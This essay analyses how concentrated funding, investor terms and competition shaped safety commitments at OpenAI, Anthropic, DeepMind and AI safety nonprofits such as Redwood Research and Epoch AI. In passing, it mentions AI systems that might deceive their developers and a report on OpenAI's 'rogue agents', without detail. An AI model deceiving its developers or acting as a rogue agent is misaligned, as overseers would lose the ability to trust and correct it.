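In February 2022, before the nonprofit's board dismissed him, Altman shared plans with Microsoft to restructure OpenAI as it became "a more commercial effort". One aim was to remove the nonprofit from formal control. His dismissal gave investors their own reason to want this, and Obsolete reports that they began to demand it.

OpenAI's investors wrote a demand for restructuring into their contracts. In October 2024 they put in $6.6 billion that would become debt unless OpenAI converted to a more conventional for-profit by October 2026. If OpenAI missed that deadline, they could ask for the money back with 10% interest. In 2025 the Japanese conglomerate SoftBank committed to a $40 billion round, but it could reduce the amount to $20 billion if OpenAI did not restructure by the end of the year.

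Together, these terms made $26.6 billion depend on restructuring. That was about a thousand times what donors had given in an average year between 2016 and 2020. The terms also gave investors more reliable leverage over OpenAI than Musk had, because he could only withhold his next $5 million, while they could reclaim money that OpenAI had already received and might have spent.

In December 2024 OpenAI proposed a restructuring in which the nonprofit would lose control and keep a minority stake. Former employees, academics and other nonprofits objected, and the attorneys general of California and Delaware, who supervise charities in those states, took an interest. In May 2025 OpenAI announced that the nonprofit would stay in control. According to ProMarket, Altman said SoftBank remained committed to the full amount, but Microsoft had not yet agreed to the new plan. Because public officials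 could challenge the outcome, investors with billions at stake could not dictate it on their own.

OpenAI completed the restructuring in October 2025. Its nonprofit became the OpenAI Foundation, and its business became a public benefit corporation, OpenAI Group. The Foundation received 26% of the company, Microsoft 27%, and other investors and employees 47%. The new shares had no cap on profits, so investors got much of what they had asked for. SoftBank completed a $41 billion investment two months later.

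The Foundation owns only 26% of the company's shares but appoints its entire board. Ebrahim therefore conflates ownership with control when he writes, in *In new piece, Professor Alnoor Ebrahim explores OpenAI's corporate shift*, that the nonprofit in effect gave up nearly three-quarters of its control. His objection that the directors would largely be supervising themselves is stronger, since all but one of them sat on both boards. Campaigners at Not For Private Gain, in their *Statement on OpenAI's Restructuring* (2025), called the restructuring contrary to the charity's mission but much better than the original proposal, because the attorneys general had obtained 20 concessions.

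The Foundation has also become dependent on a single source of wealth. It valued its stake in the company at about $130 billion, and campaigners have urged it to diversify, as The Chronicle of Philanthropy reports. If its directors delayed a product for safety reasons and the company's value fell by 5%, the Foundation would lose $6.5 billion. OpenAI's chair, Bret Taylor, sees the connection as an advantage because the nonprofit gains when the company succeeds. The company's success does help the nonprofit's budget, but the connection also gives the nonprofit a financial reason to avoid safety decisions it may need to make.

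Safety work appears to have suffered as these deadlines approached. By April 2025, according to Obsolete, OpenAI had disbanded two safety teams, reportedly cut its testing times sharply, and released models such as GPT-4.1 without the safety reports it had promised. OpenAI said it had brought safety governance together under one advisory group. None of the published investment terms required less testing, and OpenAI was racing other labs, so competition alone could have produced the same behaviour.

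### The removal of "safely"

Many critics saw the restructuring reflected in the removal of the word "safely" from OpenAI's mission statement. In its tax return for 2023, OpenAI gave its mission as building AI that "safely benefits humanity, unconstrained by a need to generate financial return". In the return for 2024, which became public in November 2025, the mission was "to ensure that artificial general intelligence benefits all of humanity". Ebrahim, who noticed the change, took it as a sign that OpenAI now put profits ahead of safety.

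*OpenAI changed its mission statement 6 times in 9 years* (Gioino, 2026) compares all the returns. The word "safely" appeared only in the returns for 2022 and 2023, but every earlier return mentioned "safe" AI in some form. By 2020 OpenAI had dropped an early statement that it wanted to "openly share our plans and capabilities". The phrase about financial return had appeared every year until 2024. Its removal is stronger evidence of commercialisation than the loss of "safely", since a company with shareholders could hardly claim to be free of any need to make money.

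OpenAI answered that "the words and approach changed to serve the same goal", and that it still planned to benefit humanity mainly by trying to build safe AGI. The dates support part of this defence. OpenAI had put almost identical wording, without "safely", into its certificate of incorporation in April 2020. The change therefore brought the tax return into line with a legal purpose that was more than five years old and predated the investors' deadlines. But Microsoft had already invested its first $1 billion nine months before the certificate.

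Ebrahim also argues that, whatever OpenAI's motives, outsiders will find it harder to hold directors to safety if neither the Foundation's mission nor the company's mentions it. Still, OpenAI can change its mission statement or its testing without changing the other, so its conduct before each release is better evidence of drift.

### Musk's lawsuit

Musk sued OpenAI, Altman and Brockman in federal court in August 2024. He claimed that he had given his $38 million on condition that OpenAI stay open source and nonprofit, and that his co-founders had breached a charitable trust and enriched themselves. OpenAI argued that the gifts were unrestricted, so it could spend them on anything within its mission. It also argued that Musk had no right to sue because he had given through intermediaries, including donor-advised funds, which legally own the money once a donor contributes it.

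Gonzalez Rogers rejected the argument about intermediaries in January 2026. She ruled that whether Musk had attached conditions to his gifts was a disputed question of fact, so the case went to trial.

The jury never answered that question. Musk had three years to sue for breach of charitable trust, so his claim was too late if he knew or should have known about the breach before August 2021. OpenAI pointed out that he had stopped his regular donations in 2017 and that it had created the for-profit in 2019. Musk replied that he had not understood the full extent of the change until Microsoft's $10 billion investment in 2023. On 18 May 2026, after a three-week trial, nine jurors took less than two hours to decide that he had sued too late, as Daily Journal's *Jurors never reached Musk's allegations that OpenAI abandoned nonprofit mission* (2026) reports. Their verdict was advisory, but Gonzalez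 Rogers accepted it and dismissed the claims, including the one against Microsoft.

The ruling therefore leaves open whether OpenAI broke its founding promises. Savitt called the decision "substantive", but it concerned when Musk should have known about the changes. The Decoder reports that Musk announced an appeal to the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states. His prospects look poor. Gonzalez Rogers said that "a substantial amount of evidence" supported the jury's finding (Goldman, 2026, *Jury rules against Elon Musk in $150 billion lawsuit against OpenAI*). The law professor Shubha Ghosh told the Wall Street Journal that appeals on such questions are very rarely possible, according to Syracuse University College of Law's *He Took Too Long*. Even a successful appeal might settle only the question of timing.

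The case also shows how weak a donor's position can be once the money has been given. Musk was the largest single donor in 2017, and nine years later he was still arguing about whether his gifts had come with conditions. SoftBank, by contrast, had its conditions in writing before it paid. Restricted grants with clear terms might have given early donors more say over the conversion, but they might also have made it harder for OpenAI to raise the money.

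### Could a thousand small donors have changed the outcome?

In *OpenAI: Governance for Public Good or Private Gain?* (2026), the legal scholars Alexandra Andhov and Ian Murray argue that OpenAI's funders helped to pull it away from its mission. They trace the safeguards that OpenAI adopted at each stage. According to the University of Auckland's *OpenAI's evolution examined amid Musk lawsuit*, they found that a small group of key funders, commercial relationships and the need for capital put these safeguards under pressure, and that OpenAI gradually shifted towards commercial priorities. They regard the public benefit corporation as "little more than a structural exercise", with the original mission now housed in a foundation that does not run the business.

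In *Elon Musk sued OpenAI and lost*, a separate article written after the verdict, Murray and Andhov (2026) accept that the Foundation controls the company "in form" but describe OpenAI in practice as a profit-seeking enterprise with a charitable shareholder. The events of November 2023 support their scepticism about formal control. But their account combines three pressures, which are hard to separate using the history of one lab. If the need for capital was the main one, a broader base of donors would have made little difference.

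The table helps separate how much money OpenAI needed from how many funders supplied it. It compares the average of $26.6 million a year that donors gave OpenAI between 2016 and 2020 with four possible yearly budgets. The first is the expansion of computing that Sutskever proposed in 2017, and the second is the most Brockman thought OpenAI would need in 2018. The third spreads Sutskever's $10 billion hardware estimate over five years. The fourth spreads the roughly $55 billion that Microsoft and SoftBank invested over the six and a half years from July 2019 to December 2025. This last figure measures capital raised, not computing costs alone, since OpenAI also had salaries to pay and revenue to spend.

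| Yearly budget | Compared with average donations | Gift needed from each of 1,000 donors | Donors needed at $1,000 each |
|---|---|---|---|
| $18 million | 0.7 times | $18,000 | 18,000 |
| $150 million | 6 times | $150,000 | 150,000 |
| $2 billion | 75 times | $2 million | 2 million |
| $8.4 billion | 316 times | $8.4 million | 8.4 million |

A thousand donors who each gave $1,000 a year would have raised $1 million a year, about 6% of the smallest budget and 0.01% of the largest. To pay for the two larger budgets, OpenAI would have needed a thousand large donors, each giving millions of dollars a year, and it had trouble finding even a few. Musk told Brockman in 2017 that when donors saw the $10 billion figure "they're going to run to the hills".

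Americans give enough money to charity in total to fund an organization like OpenAI. Duquette and colleagues counted $474 billion in major gifts to US charities in 2023, a rough guide to total giving that leaves out smaller donations. A budget of $2 billion would have been 0.4% of that sum, and $8.4 billion about 1.8%. But the people who could provide that much preferred to invest, and OpenAI had to compete with every other US charity for the remaining donations.

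In January 2018 the founders also discussed raising $10 billion from a large number of people through an initial coin offering, a public sale of digital tokens. Musk supported the idea at first, by OpenAI's account, then warned that it would cause "a massive loss of credibility", and the others also had doubts. The plan would have involved a for-profit subsidiary, and the buyers would have expected something in return, so OpenAI would probably have become commercial even with thousands of small funders.

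Having more donors could still have changed the events of 2017. If no one had supplied more than 5% of the cash, no donor could have put salaries at risk by pausing a payment, or used the pause to bargain for board seats. The founders might have had longer to design the for-profit, and perhaps to better protect the nonprofit's control of it. But they had already concluded that donations would not cover the cost of AGI, and by December 2018 they were planning the for-profit while they had enough money for two years.

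A broad base of donors might have supported a smaller lab, which could have studied safety and published its research without training the largest models. A budget of $150 million a year would have required about six times the donations OpenAI received, which is ambitious but far more realistic than raising billions. OpenAI's founders rejected this option because they believed whoever built AGI first would decide how people used it, and they did not want Google to be first.

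## Anthropic and DeepMind: safety missions inside companies with large backers

In 2015, OpenAI's founders feared competition from Google, which had bought the London lab DeepMind a year earlier. In 2021, a group of former OpenAI employees founded Anthropic, intending it to put more weight on safety. Neither DeepMind nor Anthropic was ever a charity, so neither could have drifted from its safety mission because it needed more money than donors could give. If their safety commitments weakened anyway, dependence on donors can't fully explain what happened at OpenAI.

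### Who paid for Anthropic

Anthropic (2021) announced a first funding round of $124 million, mainly for research that needed a lot of computing power. Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype who also funds AI safety research, led the round. The EA Forum lists Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and former Google chief Eric Schmidt among the other investors. Some of these backers cared about AI safety for its own sake, so any influence they had would probably have favoured it.

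The next round, in 2022, raised $580 million. Three of the six investors Anthropic named (Sam Bankman-Fried, Caroline Ellison and Nishad Singh) worked for the cryptocurrency exchange FTX or its sister trading firm. FTX's bankruptcy filings listed its stake at about $500 million, so one source had supplied about 71% of the money Anthropic had raised in the two rounds. In 2017, Musk complained of providing a similar share of OpenAI's cash.

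FTX collapsed that November. Anthropic already had the money, so it lost only the possibility of further funding from FTX, whose bankruptcy estate sold its Anthropic shares in 2024 for over $1.3 billion. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, told the journalist Alex Kantrowitz in 2025 that he had offered Bankman-Fried only non-voting shares and no board seat because he had doubts about him. FTX had paid in advance and had no vote, so it had less leverage over Anthropic than Musk had over OpenAI, where he could threaten to stop his quarterly payments.

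Amazon and Google invested next, and had put in about $18 billion and $23 billion respectively by the time Anthropic listed its shares (Lichtenberg, 2026, *Amazon and Google will own nearly 30% of Anthropic after today's IPO*). GIC, Singapore's sovereign wealth fund, led a $30 billion round in February 2026, and Anthropic raised another $65 billion in May. Its shares began trading on 19 November 2026 (Anthropic, 2026).

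| Date | Amount | Main sources |
|---|---|---|
| 2021 | $124 million | Tallinn and other individuals |
| 2022 | $580 million | FTX and its executives |
| 2023 to October 2026 | About $41 billion | Amazon and Google |
| February 2026 | $30 billion | Investors led by GIC |
| May 2026 | $65 billion | Investors including Altimeter Capital |
| November 2026 | $117.6 billion | The public ($91.6 billion) and seven technology companies ($26 billion) |

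The rows may overlap, since Amazon and Google could have paid some of their money through the 2026 rounds. Even so, Anthropic's funding clearly became less concentrated among a few funders as it grew. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, calculates that the company had raised $141 billion before the listing. Amazon and Google together had supplied about 29% of that, compared with FTX's 71% in 2022.

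### Investors who also supply the computers

Amazon held 14.6% of Anthropic after the listing and Google 13.4%, all in non-voting shares. The seven companies that bought $26 billion of shares alongside the public, including Google, Microsoft and the chipmaker Nvidia, also received non-voting shares. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) states that these shares carry the same financial rights as ordinary ones and mostly belong to "strategic business partners". Voting shares would not have given the partners much power, because the founders hold 50.1% of the general vote and a separate trust elects most of the directors.

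The partners influence Anthropic mainly by supplying computing power and customers. Anthropic has promised to spend at least $121.3 billion with Google by July 2033 and $110 billion with Amazon by April 2036, whether or not it uses the computing power. SiliconANGLE (2026) reports that it also agreed to pay SpaceX, which develops competing models, $1.25 billion a month through 2029. Lichtenberg reports that about 44% of Anthropic's revenue between January and September 2026 came from customers who bought through the cloud marketplaces of Amazon, Google and Microsoft, up from 11% in 2023. In its prospectus, Anthropic warns that the cloud companies might put their own computing needs first, or those of competitors they have invested in.

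Losing a computing supplier could stop a lab from serving its existing customers, whereas losing a donor takes away future gifts. Suppliers are also harder to replace than donors, because few companies have gigawatts of spare capacity. But a long contract makes it harder for a supplier to leave. Anthropic has also avoided the exclusive arrangement that OpenAI made with Microsoft. It signed agreements with Amazon, Google and SpaceX within weeks of each other, according to GIC (2026), and sells its models on all three of the largest cloud platforms.

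Anthropic still receives some money only if it meets certain conditions. *Anthropic After the IPO* (Zinner, 2026) reports that before the listing, Google had agreed to provide up to $20 billion more on such conditions. Google's purchase of $10 billion in shares halved that amount. The contracts also specify what happens if Anthropic doesn't pay its rent. Zinner notes that these terms give suppliers rights that their shares do not, but that no one has shown a supplier using them to apply pressure.

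The suppliers depend on Anthropic as well. Amazon's stake was worth about $161 billion at the listing price, and Anthropic shares accounted for most of the $62.9 billion in gains that Amazon recorded on private investments in the first nine months of 2026. This dependence weakens Amazon's bargaining position but doesn't make it more interested in safety. Amazon may not need to threaten Anthropic, because both companies gain when Anthropic trains larger models and sells more of their output.

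Anthropic's fixed costs also put pressure on it to keep selling. Its contracts require it to pay about $70.7 billion in the year from October 2026. Its revenue in the third quarter of 2026 was $16.8 billion, or $67.2 billion a year at that rate. A long pause in sales would therefore be very expensive, even if every investor approved of it. Anthropic can afford one for now. It had $131 billion on hand before the listing and expected to keep about $117 billion of the proceeds, which together would cover more than three years of contract payments at the same rate.

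### The promise to pause

Anthropic introduced its Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023. The policy required stricter safeguards for models with more dangerous capabilities, such as the ability to help people make biological weapons. Under the original wording, quoted by PC Gamer, Anthropic had to "temporarily pause training of more powerful models" if it could not keep up with the necessary safety procedures. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI policy research organisation GovAI, explains that the commitment covered deployment as well as development.

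Version 3.0, which took effect on 24 February 2026, removed that commitment. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) now separates what the company plans to do whatever its rivals do from what it recommends for the whole industry. The industry recommendations are stricter, and Anthropic writes that "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally". For example, if a model could greatly speed up AI research, Anthropic recommends that its developer make a strong argument that even state-backed thieves could not use it to cause a catastrophe. Anthropic itself plans to pursue ambitious security research, log its AI development and publish its findings, but it does not guarantee how safe the model would be.

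The new policy also added obligations. Anthropic must publish a report on its models' risks every three to six months, and outside experts must review it in certain cases. It must also publish safety goals, which it describes as public goals rather than hard commitments, and grade its own progress toward them. It promised to follow the industry recommendations if it could be confident that other relevant developers were doing the same.

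Anthropic (2026) gave three reasons for the change. Its tests could no longer clearly show whether a model had crossed a danger threshold, which weakened its case for asking others to act. The US government had become less interested in regulating AI. And one company might be unable to achieve the strictest safeguards, since RAND, a research group, had judged in a report that the highest level of security was "currently not possible". Anthropic also cited "heightened competition" in a statement to Business Insider, quoted by Firstpost.

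Anthropic's main argument is that a lone pause could make the world less safe. Suppose a pause removes the risk $r_A$ from Anthropic's own models, but adds $\Delta r_B$ to the risk from its rivals, who take its customers and set the pace. The total risk changes by

$$\Delta R = \Delta r_B - r_A$$

The argument works only if $\Delta r_B$ is larger than $r_A$. Showing that rivals would carry on isn't enough, because they might have carried on at much the same speed anyway. Anthropic offered no estimate of either quantity, and the comparison would depend on how dangerous its own model was at the time.

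Anthropic also acknowledged that this situation "has not yet arisen", and that it had met the policy's existing requirements at reasonable cost. A promise to pause is mainly useful when pausing is costly, and Anthropic withdrew this one before it reached that point, though one could credit the company with admitting in advance that it might not keep the promise. Semafor quotes a board member who said the company no longer wanted to tie itself "to the mast", which was the purpose of the original commitment.

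### The critics' replies

In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz reports that many outsiders who follow Anthropic closely thought it had broken its commitments. Some concluded that no lab's safety commitments were worth much. Many expected Anthropic to keep making some effort on safety, but nothing that would seriously interfere with its business.

On 18 November 2026, the day before the shares began trading, the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit in San Francisco, organised a broader criticism of Anthropic. *The MisAnthropic Statement* accuses the company of racing to build AI that improves itself while warning of the danger, and of using "safety branding to court investors, employees, and the public". It concludes that Anthropic "is not a safe AI company". The signatories include the psychologist Steven Pinker, the computer scientist Judea Pearl and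 the economist Oliver Hart. *'Not a safe AI company'* (Constantin, 2026) notes that both AI safety researchers and people who want AI built as fast as possible signed.

The centre said that Anthropic had presented self-improving AI to investors as an advantage, had in February dropped its unilateral commitments to pause, and had lobbied to weaken AI safety bills. The charge about the commitments is accurate, but the signatories' claim that Anthropic "quietly" weakened its pledges is harder to defend, because the company published the new policy with a long explanation. Mowshowitz's reading of the share prospectus supports the charge about investors. He describes self-improving AI as the company's core business plan, and says Anthropic plays down the danger and its willingness to make sacrifices for safety.

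The signatories blame Anthropic's own "attempt to amass power in the name of the greater good", and see its reputation for safety as a way to attract money. They do not accuse investors of forcing the company to change. If they are right, the company's ambition came before its funding.

### The dispute with the Pentagon

In the same week that it dropped the commitment to pause, Anthropic refused to let a powerful customer, the US Defense Department, use its Claude models without the company's restrictions. Anthropic would not remove its safeguards against two uses, which eWeek's *Anthropic Becomes World's Most Valuable AI Startup After $965B Valuation Surge* identifies as mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous weapons. OpenAI reached its own agreement with the Pentagon within days.

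The Pentagon designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk, a label that can shut a company out of defence work, and Anthropic sued. The law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer reported in November 2026 that a federal court in California had found that a parallel designation under a different law was unconstitutional retaliation for the company's speech. But a federal appeals court upheld the Pentagon's designation by two votes to one on 25 September. The majority accepted the government's argument that Anthropic's ability to influence its models was itself a security risk. In October, Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case, according to The Next Web.

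The dispute shows that a lab can refuse a powerful customer and accept serious consequences, but it is weaker evidence that a lab could refuse a backer it depends on. Anthropic's Pentagon contract was worth at most $200 million, about 1% of its revenue in the third quarter of 2026 alone. The company was smaller when it refused, but even then it could easily replace the money. Refusing Amazon or Google would be much harder, because Anthropic could not quickly replace the computing power they provide.

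The Pentagon's power came from the state's authority over contractors, which a private donor doesn't have. An analysis that applied resource dependence theory only to Anthropic's revenue would badly underestimate that power. The designation could also deter other labs with less cash from setting similar limits.

Anthropic wanted defence work only on certain terms, but the limit it was defending was narrower than its earlier one. According to the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026), Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all banned military uses of their models, then gradually reversed course between 2024 and 2026.

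### DeepMind's attempt to become independent

To protect their mission, DeepMind's founders obtained an agreement around the time they sold the company to Google that an ethics board would control any artificial general intelligence they built, Hal Hodson reported in the magazine *1843* in 2019. Neither company published the names of the board's members.

DeepMind's founders then spent years asking Google for a more independent legal form. In May 2021, Parmy Olson of The Wall Street Journal described the talks, citing people familiar with them. Among other ideas, the founders had proposed a structure that nonprofits use, because they thought no single company should control such powerful technology. In April 2021, DeepMind told its staff that Google had ended the talks and that a board made up mostly of senior Google executives would review the ethics of DeepMind's work.

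DeepMind had little to bargain with except its researchers. Its accounts for 2019 show a loss of £477 million, and Google's parent group forgave £1.1 billion in loans to the lab that year. Nearly all of DeepMind's money came from a single payer, which put its Herfindahl index close to 1. Google also owned the company outright, so it could refuse DeepMind's requests without threatening to withdraw money.

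The failed talks are good evidence that a dominant backer can block a legal safeguard, but they don't show that Google used its control to weaken safety. The clearest commercial shift came later. In April 2023, five months after OpenAI launched ChatGPT, Google merged DeepMind with its other main AI research group, and the combined lab later built the company's Gemini products. In February 2025, Google removed from its published principles a pledge not to develop AI for weapons or surveillance. DeepMind's owner hadn't changed since 2014, so a change of funder can't explain the timing. New competition explains it better, although DeepMind might have resisted the merger if it had won independence.

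### Investors, competitors or founders?

There is little direct evidence that investors pushed Anthropic to drop its promise. No published contract required it to do so, and its largest backers had no votes. If concentrated funding alone explained drift toward commercial goals, Anthropic should have drifted most when FTX supplied most of its money, but it dropped the promise after its funding had become less concentrated. However, a company that hopes to go public has a reason to drop a promise that could halt its main product, even if no investor asks it to. *What could be more topical on the EAF*, a critical essay about Anthropic, argues that fundraising and competition drive the company's practical decisions more than its formal safeguards do.

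Anthropic's first major decision as a listed company was to delay training its next model by at least six weeks to improve security and alignment, meaning how reliably the model follows human intentions and values. Amodei announced the delay on 30 November 2026, and Nolan (2026) reports in *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* that the shares rose about 7% when the market opened. Shareholders evidently don't punish every delay. But they may have considered six weeks a small sacrifice, and a single morning's trading can't show how they would react to a year's delay. Lifland (2026) argues in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* that making the risks very small would probably take many years of slower development.

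There is more evidence for competition as an explanation. Anthropic named it as a reason, and the heads of both Anthropic and Google DeepMind had suggested that no company could slow down alone without regulation. The researcher Jacob Coxon, who had worked at both Anthropic and OpenAI, said when he resigned in September 2026 that the two labs cared more about beating each other and foreign rivals than about safety, according to Fortune (2026). The retreat from bans on military work also points to competition, since a subsidiary, a company under a nonprofit's control and a public benefit corporation all took part despite their different structures. However, government demand for military AI could have tempted all three even without a race.

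Competition is also a convenient excuse, because it lets a company blame its rivals. But companies don't always give in to it. Anthropic kept its limits on surveillance and weapons when a rival was ready to take the Pentagon's business.

The founders' own judgement more easily explains that refusal and the delay in November. The founders have enough votes to outweigh other shareholders, and they believe a leading lab can improve the whole industry. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, writes that this strategy works better for the company in front, but admits that "being ahead also accelerates the field". He says Anthropic has repeatedly given up revenue or part of its lead for its mission. On this view, commercial success is part of the safety plan, so the founders could loosen a commitment in good faith without any pressure from investors. But this explanation can account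 for almost any decision after the event, which weakens it.

The three causes also reinforce one another. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) blames a race among a few companies "to win market share and attract investor cash". A lab that falls behind may find it harder to raise money, and without money it will fall further behind. Removing one cause might weaken the others.

Private records could help separate these explanations, as they did at OpenAI's trial. If investors or cloud suppliers objected before February 2026 to the promise to pause, the case that funders influenced the decision would be much stronger. If internal discussions were mainly about when rivals would release their models, competition would look more important. Records from before the large investments would show whether the founders already doubted the promise when they made it.

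Anthropic's future behaviour will be another test of whether fundraising or competition caused the change. The company has about $248 billion from its reserves and the listing, so it doesn't need new investors soon. If the need to raise money caused the change, Anthropic should now find it easier to make binding promises again. If competition caused it, Anthropic should wait to make them until its rivals accept similar limits, then honour its promise to match those limits. If it still refuses at that point, the founders will have to explain why.

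## Safety research nonprofits and their dependence on a few foundations

OpenAI needed more money than donors would give, so its history doesn't show how dependence on a few donors affects a nonprofit when donations are enough. Nonprofits that study or test AI models are better examples because they don't train frontier models themselves. Redwood Research, which develops ways to control AI systems that might try to deceive their developers, spent $2.9 million in 2024, according to *Who Funds the Watchdogs*, an essay on the finances of AI evaluators. Many foundations could afford that, but most of the field's money passes through one grantmaker.

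### One grantmaker's share of the field

That grantmaker is Coefficient Giving, which was called Open Philanthropy until November 2025. Most of its money comes from Dustin Moskovitz, one of Anthropic's early investors, and his wife, Cari Tuna, through their foundation Good Ventures. In 2025, Coefficient Giving gave about $400 million to AI safety, out of roughly $554 million from the field's main funders. The table shows the Herfindahl index calculation, using each grantmaker's share of funding.

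| Funder | 2025 | Squared share | Expected in 2026 | Squared share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving | $400m | 0.521 | $1,000m | 0.316 |
| Longview Philanthropy, an adviser to large donors | $60m | 0.012 | $350m | 0.039 |
| OpenAI Foundation | $0 | 0 | $250m | 0.020 |
| Macroscopic Ventures | $30m | 0.003 | $100m | 0.003 |
| Survival and Flourishing Fund | $35m | 0.004 | $30m | under 0.001 |
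| Smaller funders, squared separately | $29m | 0.001 | $50m | under 0.001 |
| **Total** | **$554m** | **0.54** | **$1,780m** | **0.38** |

The field therefore goes from the equivalent of 1.8 funders of equal size to 2.6. Coefficient Giving's share drops from 72% to 56%, even though its giving grows 2.5-fold.

Much of this is guesswork. The $400 million covers only Coefficient Giving's published grants. Longview's figure for 2026 is based on the assumption that it will direct as much money in the second half of the year as in the first. The OpenAI Foundation's figure is a rough estimate based on $130 million in grants so far. If Longview and the OpenAI Foundation gave half as much as expected, the index would be 0.48.

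The $1 billion for Coefficient Giving may also be too high. Its chief executive, Alexander Berger, expects it to give away $2 billion in 2026, about half of it to global health charities, according to TNW's *The nonprofit that investigated OpenAI’s rogue agents runs on a $36m grant*. For the $1 billion to be right, AI safety would have to get nearly all of the rest, but Coefficient Giving supports about a dozen causes. If AI safety got $700 million, the index would be 0.31. The table also counts some money twice, because a few of the smaller funders get part of their budgets from the larger ones, but those sums are too small to matter much.

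Estimates covering a longer period differ even more. *Who Funds the Watchdogs* puts Coefficient Giving's share of AI safety research funding since 2017 at only 30 to 40%, probably because it counts different grants and funders.

An index for the whole field doesn't show how much any one nonprofit depends on its largest donor. Epoch AI, which publishes data on AI progress, names everyone who has given it $70,000 or more. Its *Funders* page lists donations totaling $50.1 million since 2022, of which $47.8 million came from Coefficient Giving. Calculated by payer, the index for these donations is about 0.91. A single Coefficient Giving grant of $22.7 million in October 2026 was ten times as large as all the other donors' listed gifts combined.

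Coefficient Giving knows that its share is a problem. In Coefficient Giving's *AI Safety and Security Need More Funders* (2025), it asks other donors to "correct our blind spots" and reports that many of its top grantees want only a minority of their money to come from any one source. If a nonprofit limits its largest donor to a share $m$ of its budget, each dollar from someone else allows it to accept a further

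$$\frac{m}{1-m}$$

dollars from the largest donor. With a limit of one half, that is another dollar. Coefficient Giving presents this as an opportunity for new donors, whose gifts it will in effect match. But the same arithmetic applies when a donor leaves. A nonprofit at its limit that loses $1 million from a small foundation must also turn down $1 million from its patron, or break its own rule.

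### Separate funders, shared judgement

Having more funders makes a nonprofit more independent only if those funders decide independently of one another. Coefficient Giving advises more than 20 individual donors who give to AI safety. If five of them funded the same nonprofit on its recommendation, and Coefficient Giving later withdrew that recommendation, the nonprofit could lose all five.

Funders also have ties to the labs their grantees examine. Moskovitz was a non-voting observer on Anthropic's board. *One of Anthropic's Biggest I.P.O. Winners Feels a Bit Uneasy* (Jacobine, 2026) reproduces a New York Times report that Moskovitz and Tuna moved their Anthropic shares into a nonprofit in early 2025 so that they would not profit personally. Their spokesman declined to name the nonprofit. The transfer removes one conflict of interest, but the nonprofit still has more to give away when Anthropic's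 shares rise. Holden Karnofsky, who co-founded Open Philanthropy, is married to Anthropic's president and joined the company's staff in January 2025. *Who Funds the Watchdogs* found no evidence that his job has influenced Coefficient Giving's grants.

Jaan Tallinn, who led Anthropic's first funding round, pays for the Survival and Flourishing Fund and is the main funder of SaferAI, which scores AI companies on their safety practices. An Anthropic researcher advises SaferAI on its projects, including its scoring method. Anthropic consistently gets the highest score. But SaferAI has repeatedly lowered that score, from 2.2 out of 5 to the equivalent of 1.7, so Tallinn's investment in Anthropic has evidently not prevented criticism.

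The Center for AI Safety is a similar case. It got nearly half its operating revenue from Open Philanthropy in 2022 and 2023, and in November 2026 it organised the statement that called Anthropic "not a safe AI company". But this is only weak evidence of independence, because Moskovitz had also come to think that Anthropic should slow down. It would be stronger evidence if a grantee criticised something its funder still supported.

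In *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation*, Bak-Coleman (2026) argues that such ties undermine public trust whether or not they influence anyone. He examined the twelve members of the AI Evaluator Forum, a group that wants AI companies to rely on "meaningfully independent" evaluators. Many of the members share funders, and their staff have moved between labs, foundations and evaluators. The head of one member, Guidelight, previously worked for OpenAI, Longview and a research centre that effective altruist donors supported. Bak-Coleman asks how people would react if investors in BP and Shell funded the charities that paid for inspections of oil companies.

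His map of connections doesn't show that any evaluator changed a finding. The connections also exist partly because the field is small, since few people outside the labs know enough to test frontier models. But an evaluator's honesty is usually established by having someone else check its work, and in this field the second evaluator would often have the same funders.

### Money that depends on the labs' success

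Much of the new money for philanthropy will come from people who own part of a lab. In May 2026 Nan Ransohoff of the payments company Stripe estimated that the OpenAI Foundation, Anthropic's founders and Anthropic's employees together held about $370 billion in philanthropic assets. If they gave away 10% a year, they would give $37 billion annually. Berger's own projection of roughly $40 billion is essentially the same estimate, as TNW points out. Berger notes that this would be less than a tenth of all US giving. Even so, 5% of it would roughly double funding for AI safety.

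The projection multiplies two uncertain numbers, the value of the assets and the share that donors pay out each year. Ransohoff thinks giving could approach $100 billion a year if valuations doubled and donors paid out more, which would require a payout rate of about 13.5%. If valuations halved and donors paid out 5%, annual giving would be about $9 billion.

Share prices can change these sums quickly. Anthropic has promised 5% of its shares to a public benefit fund, according to Marketplace's *Anthropic and Elon Musk announced big philanthropic plans. But who benefits?* (2026), and KQED's *Anthropic’s Record IPO Raises Hopes for a Charitable Windfall* reports that the company's seven founders have pledged to give away 80% of their equity. *Anthropic Stock Sputters After Historic IPO* (Tangermann, 2026) reports that the shares rose above $111 on the first day of trading and then settled at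 around $97, which valued the company at over $1.3 trillion. A 5% stake lost about $9 billion in that fall, five times what AI safety funders expect to give in all of 2026.

New donors could therefore make the field's funding less concentrated but also less stable. Suppose the correlation between funders' giving was 0.2 when the index was 0.54, and that lab-derived money lowered the index to 0.38 but raised the correlation to 0.6. By the volatility formula used earlier for nonprofits' revenue, the field's total funding would go from 80% as volatile as one funder's giving to 87%. The correlations are invented, but the example shows that stability depends on how closely funders' giving moves together as well as on how many funders there are.

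A slump in AI shares could shrink the budget for examining AI just when the need for it grew, according to TNW. Epoch AI, by contrast, invests part of its savings in AI and semiconductor shares because it expects any gains to come when its work matters most. Which view is right depends on why prices move. Evaluators may have less to do if prices fall because AI progress has stalled, but they will have more work and less money if prices fall after a serious accident.

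The incentives may be a bigger problem than the volatility. An evaluator that finds a serious fault in a new model could delay the model's release and lower the value of the shares that fund the evaluator's next grant. The OpenAI Foundation is the clearest example of this conflict, because it is one of OpenAI's largest shareholders and holds most of its wealth in those shares. It plans to spend at least $1 billion across all its causes in 2026. Wojciech Zaremba, an OpenAI co-founder, runs the team responsible for its AI safety grants.

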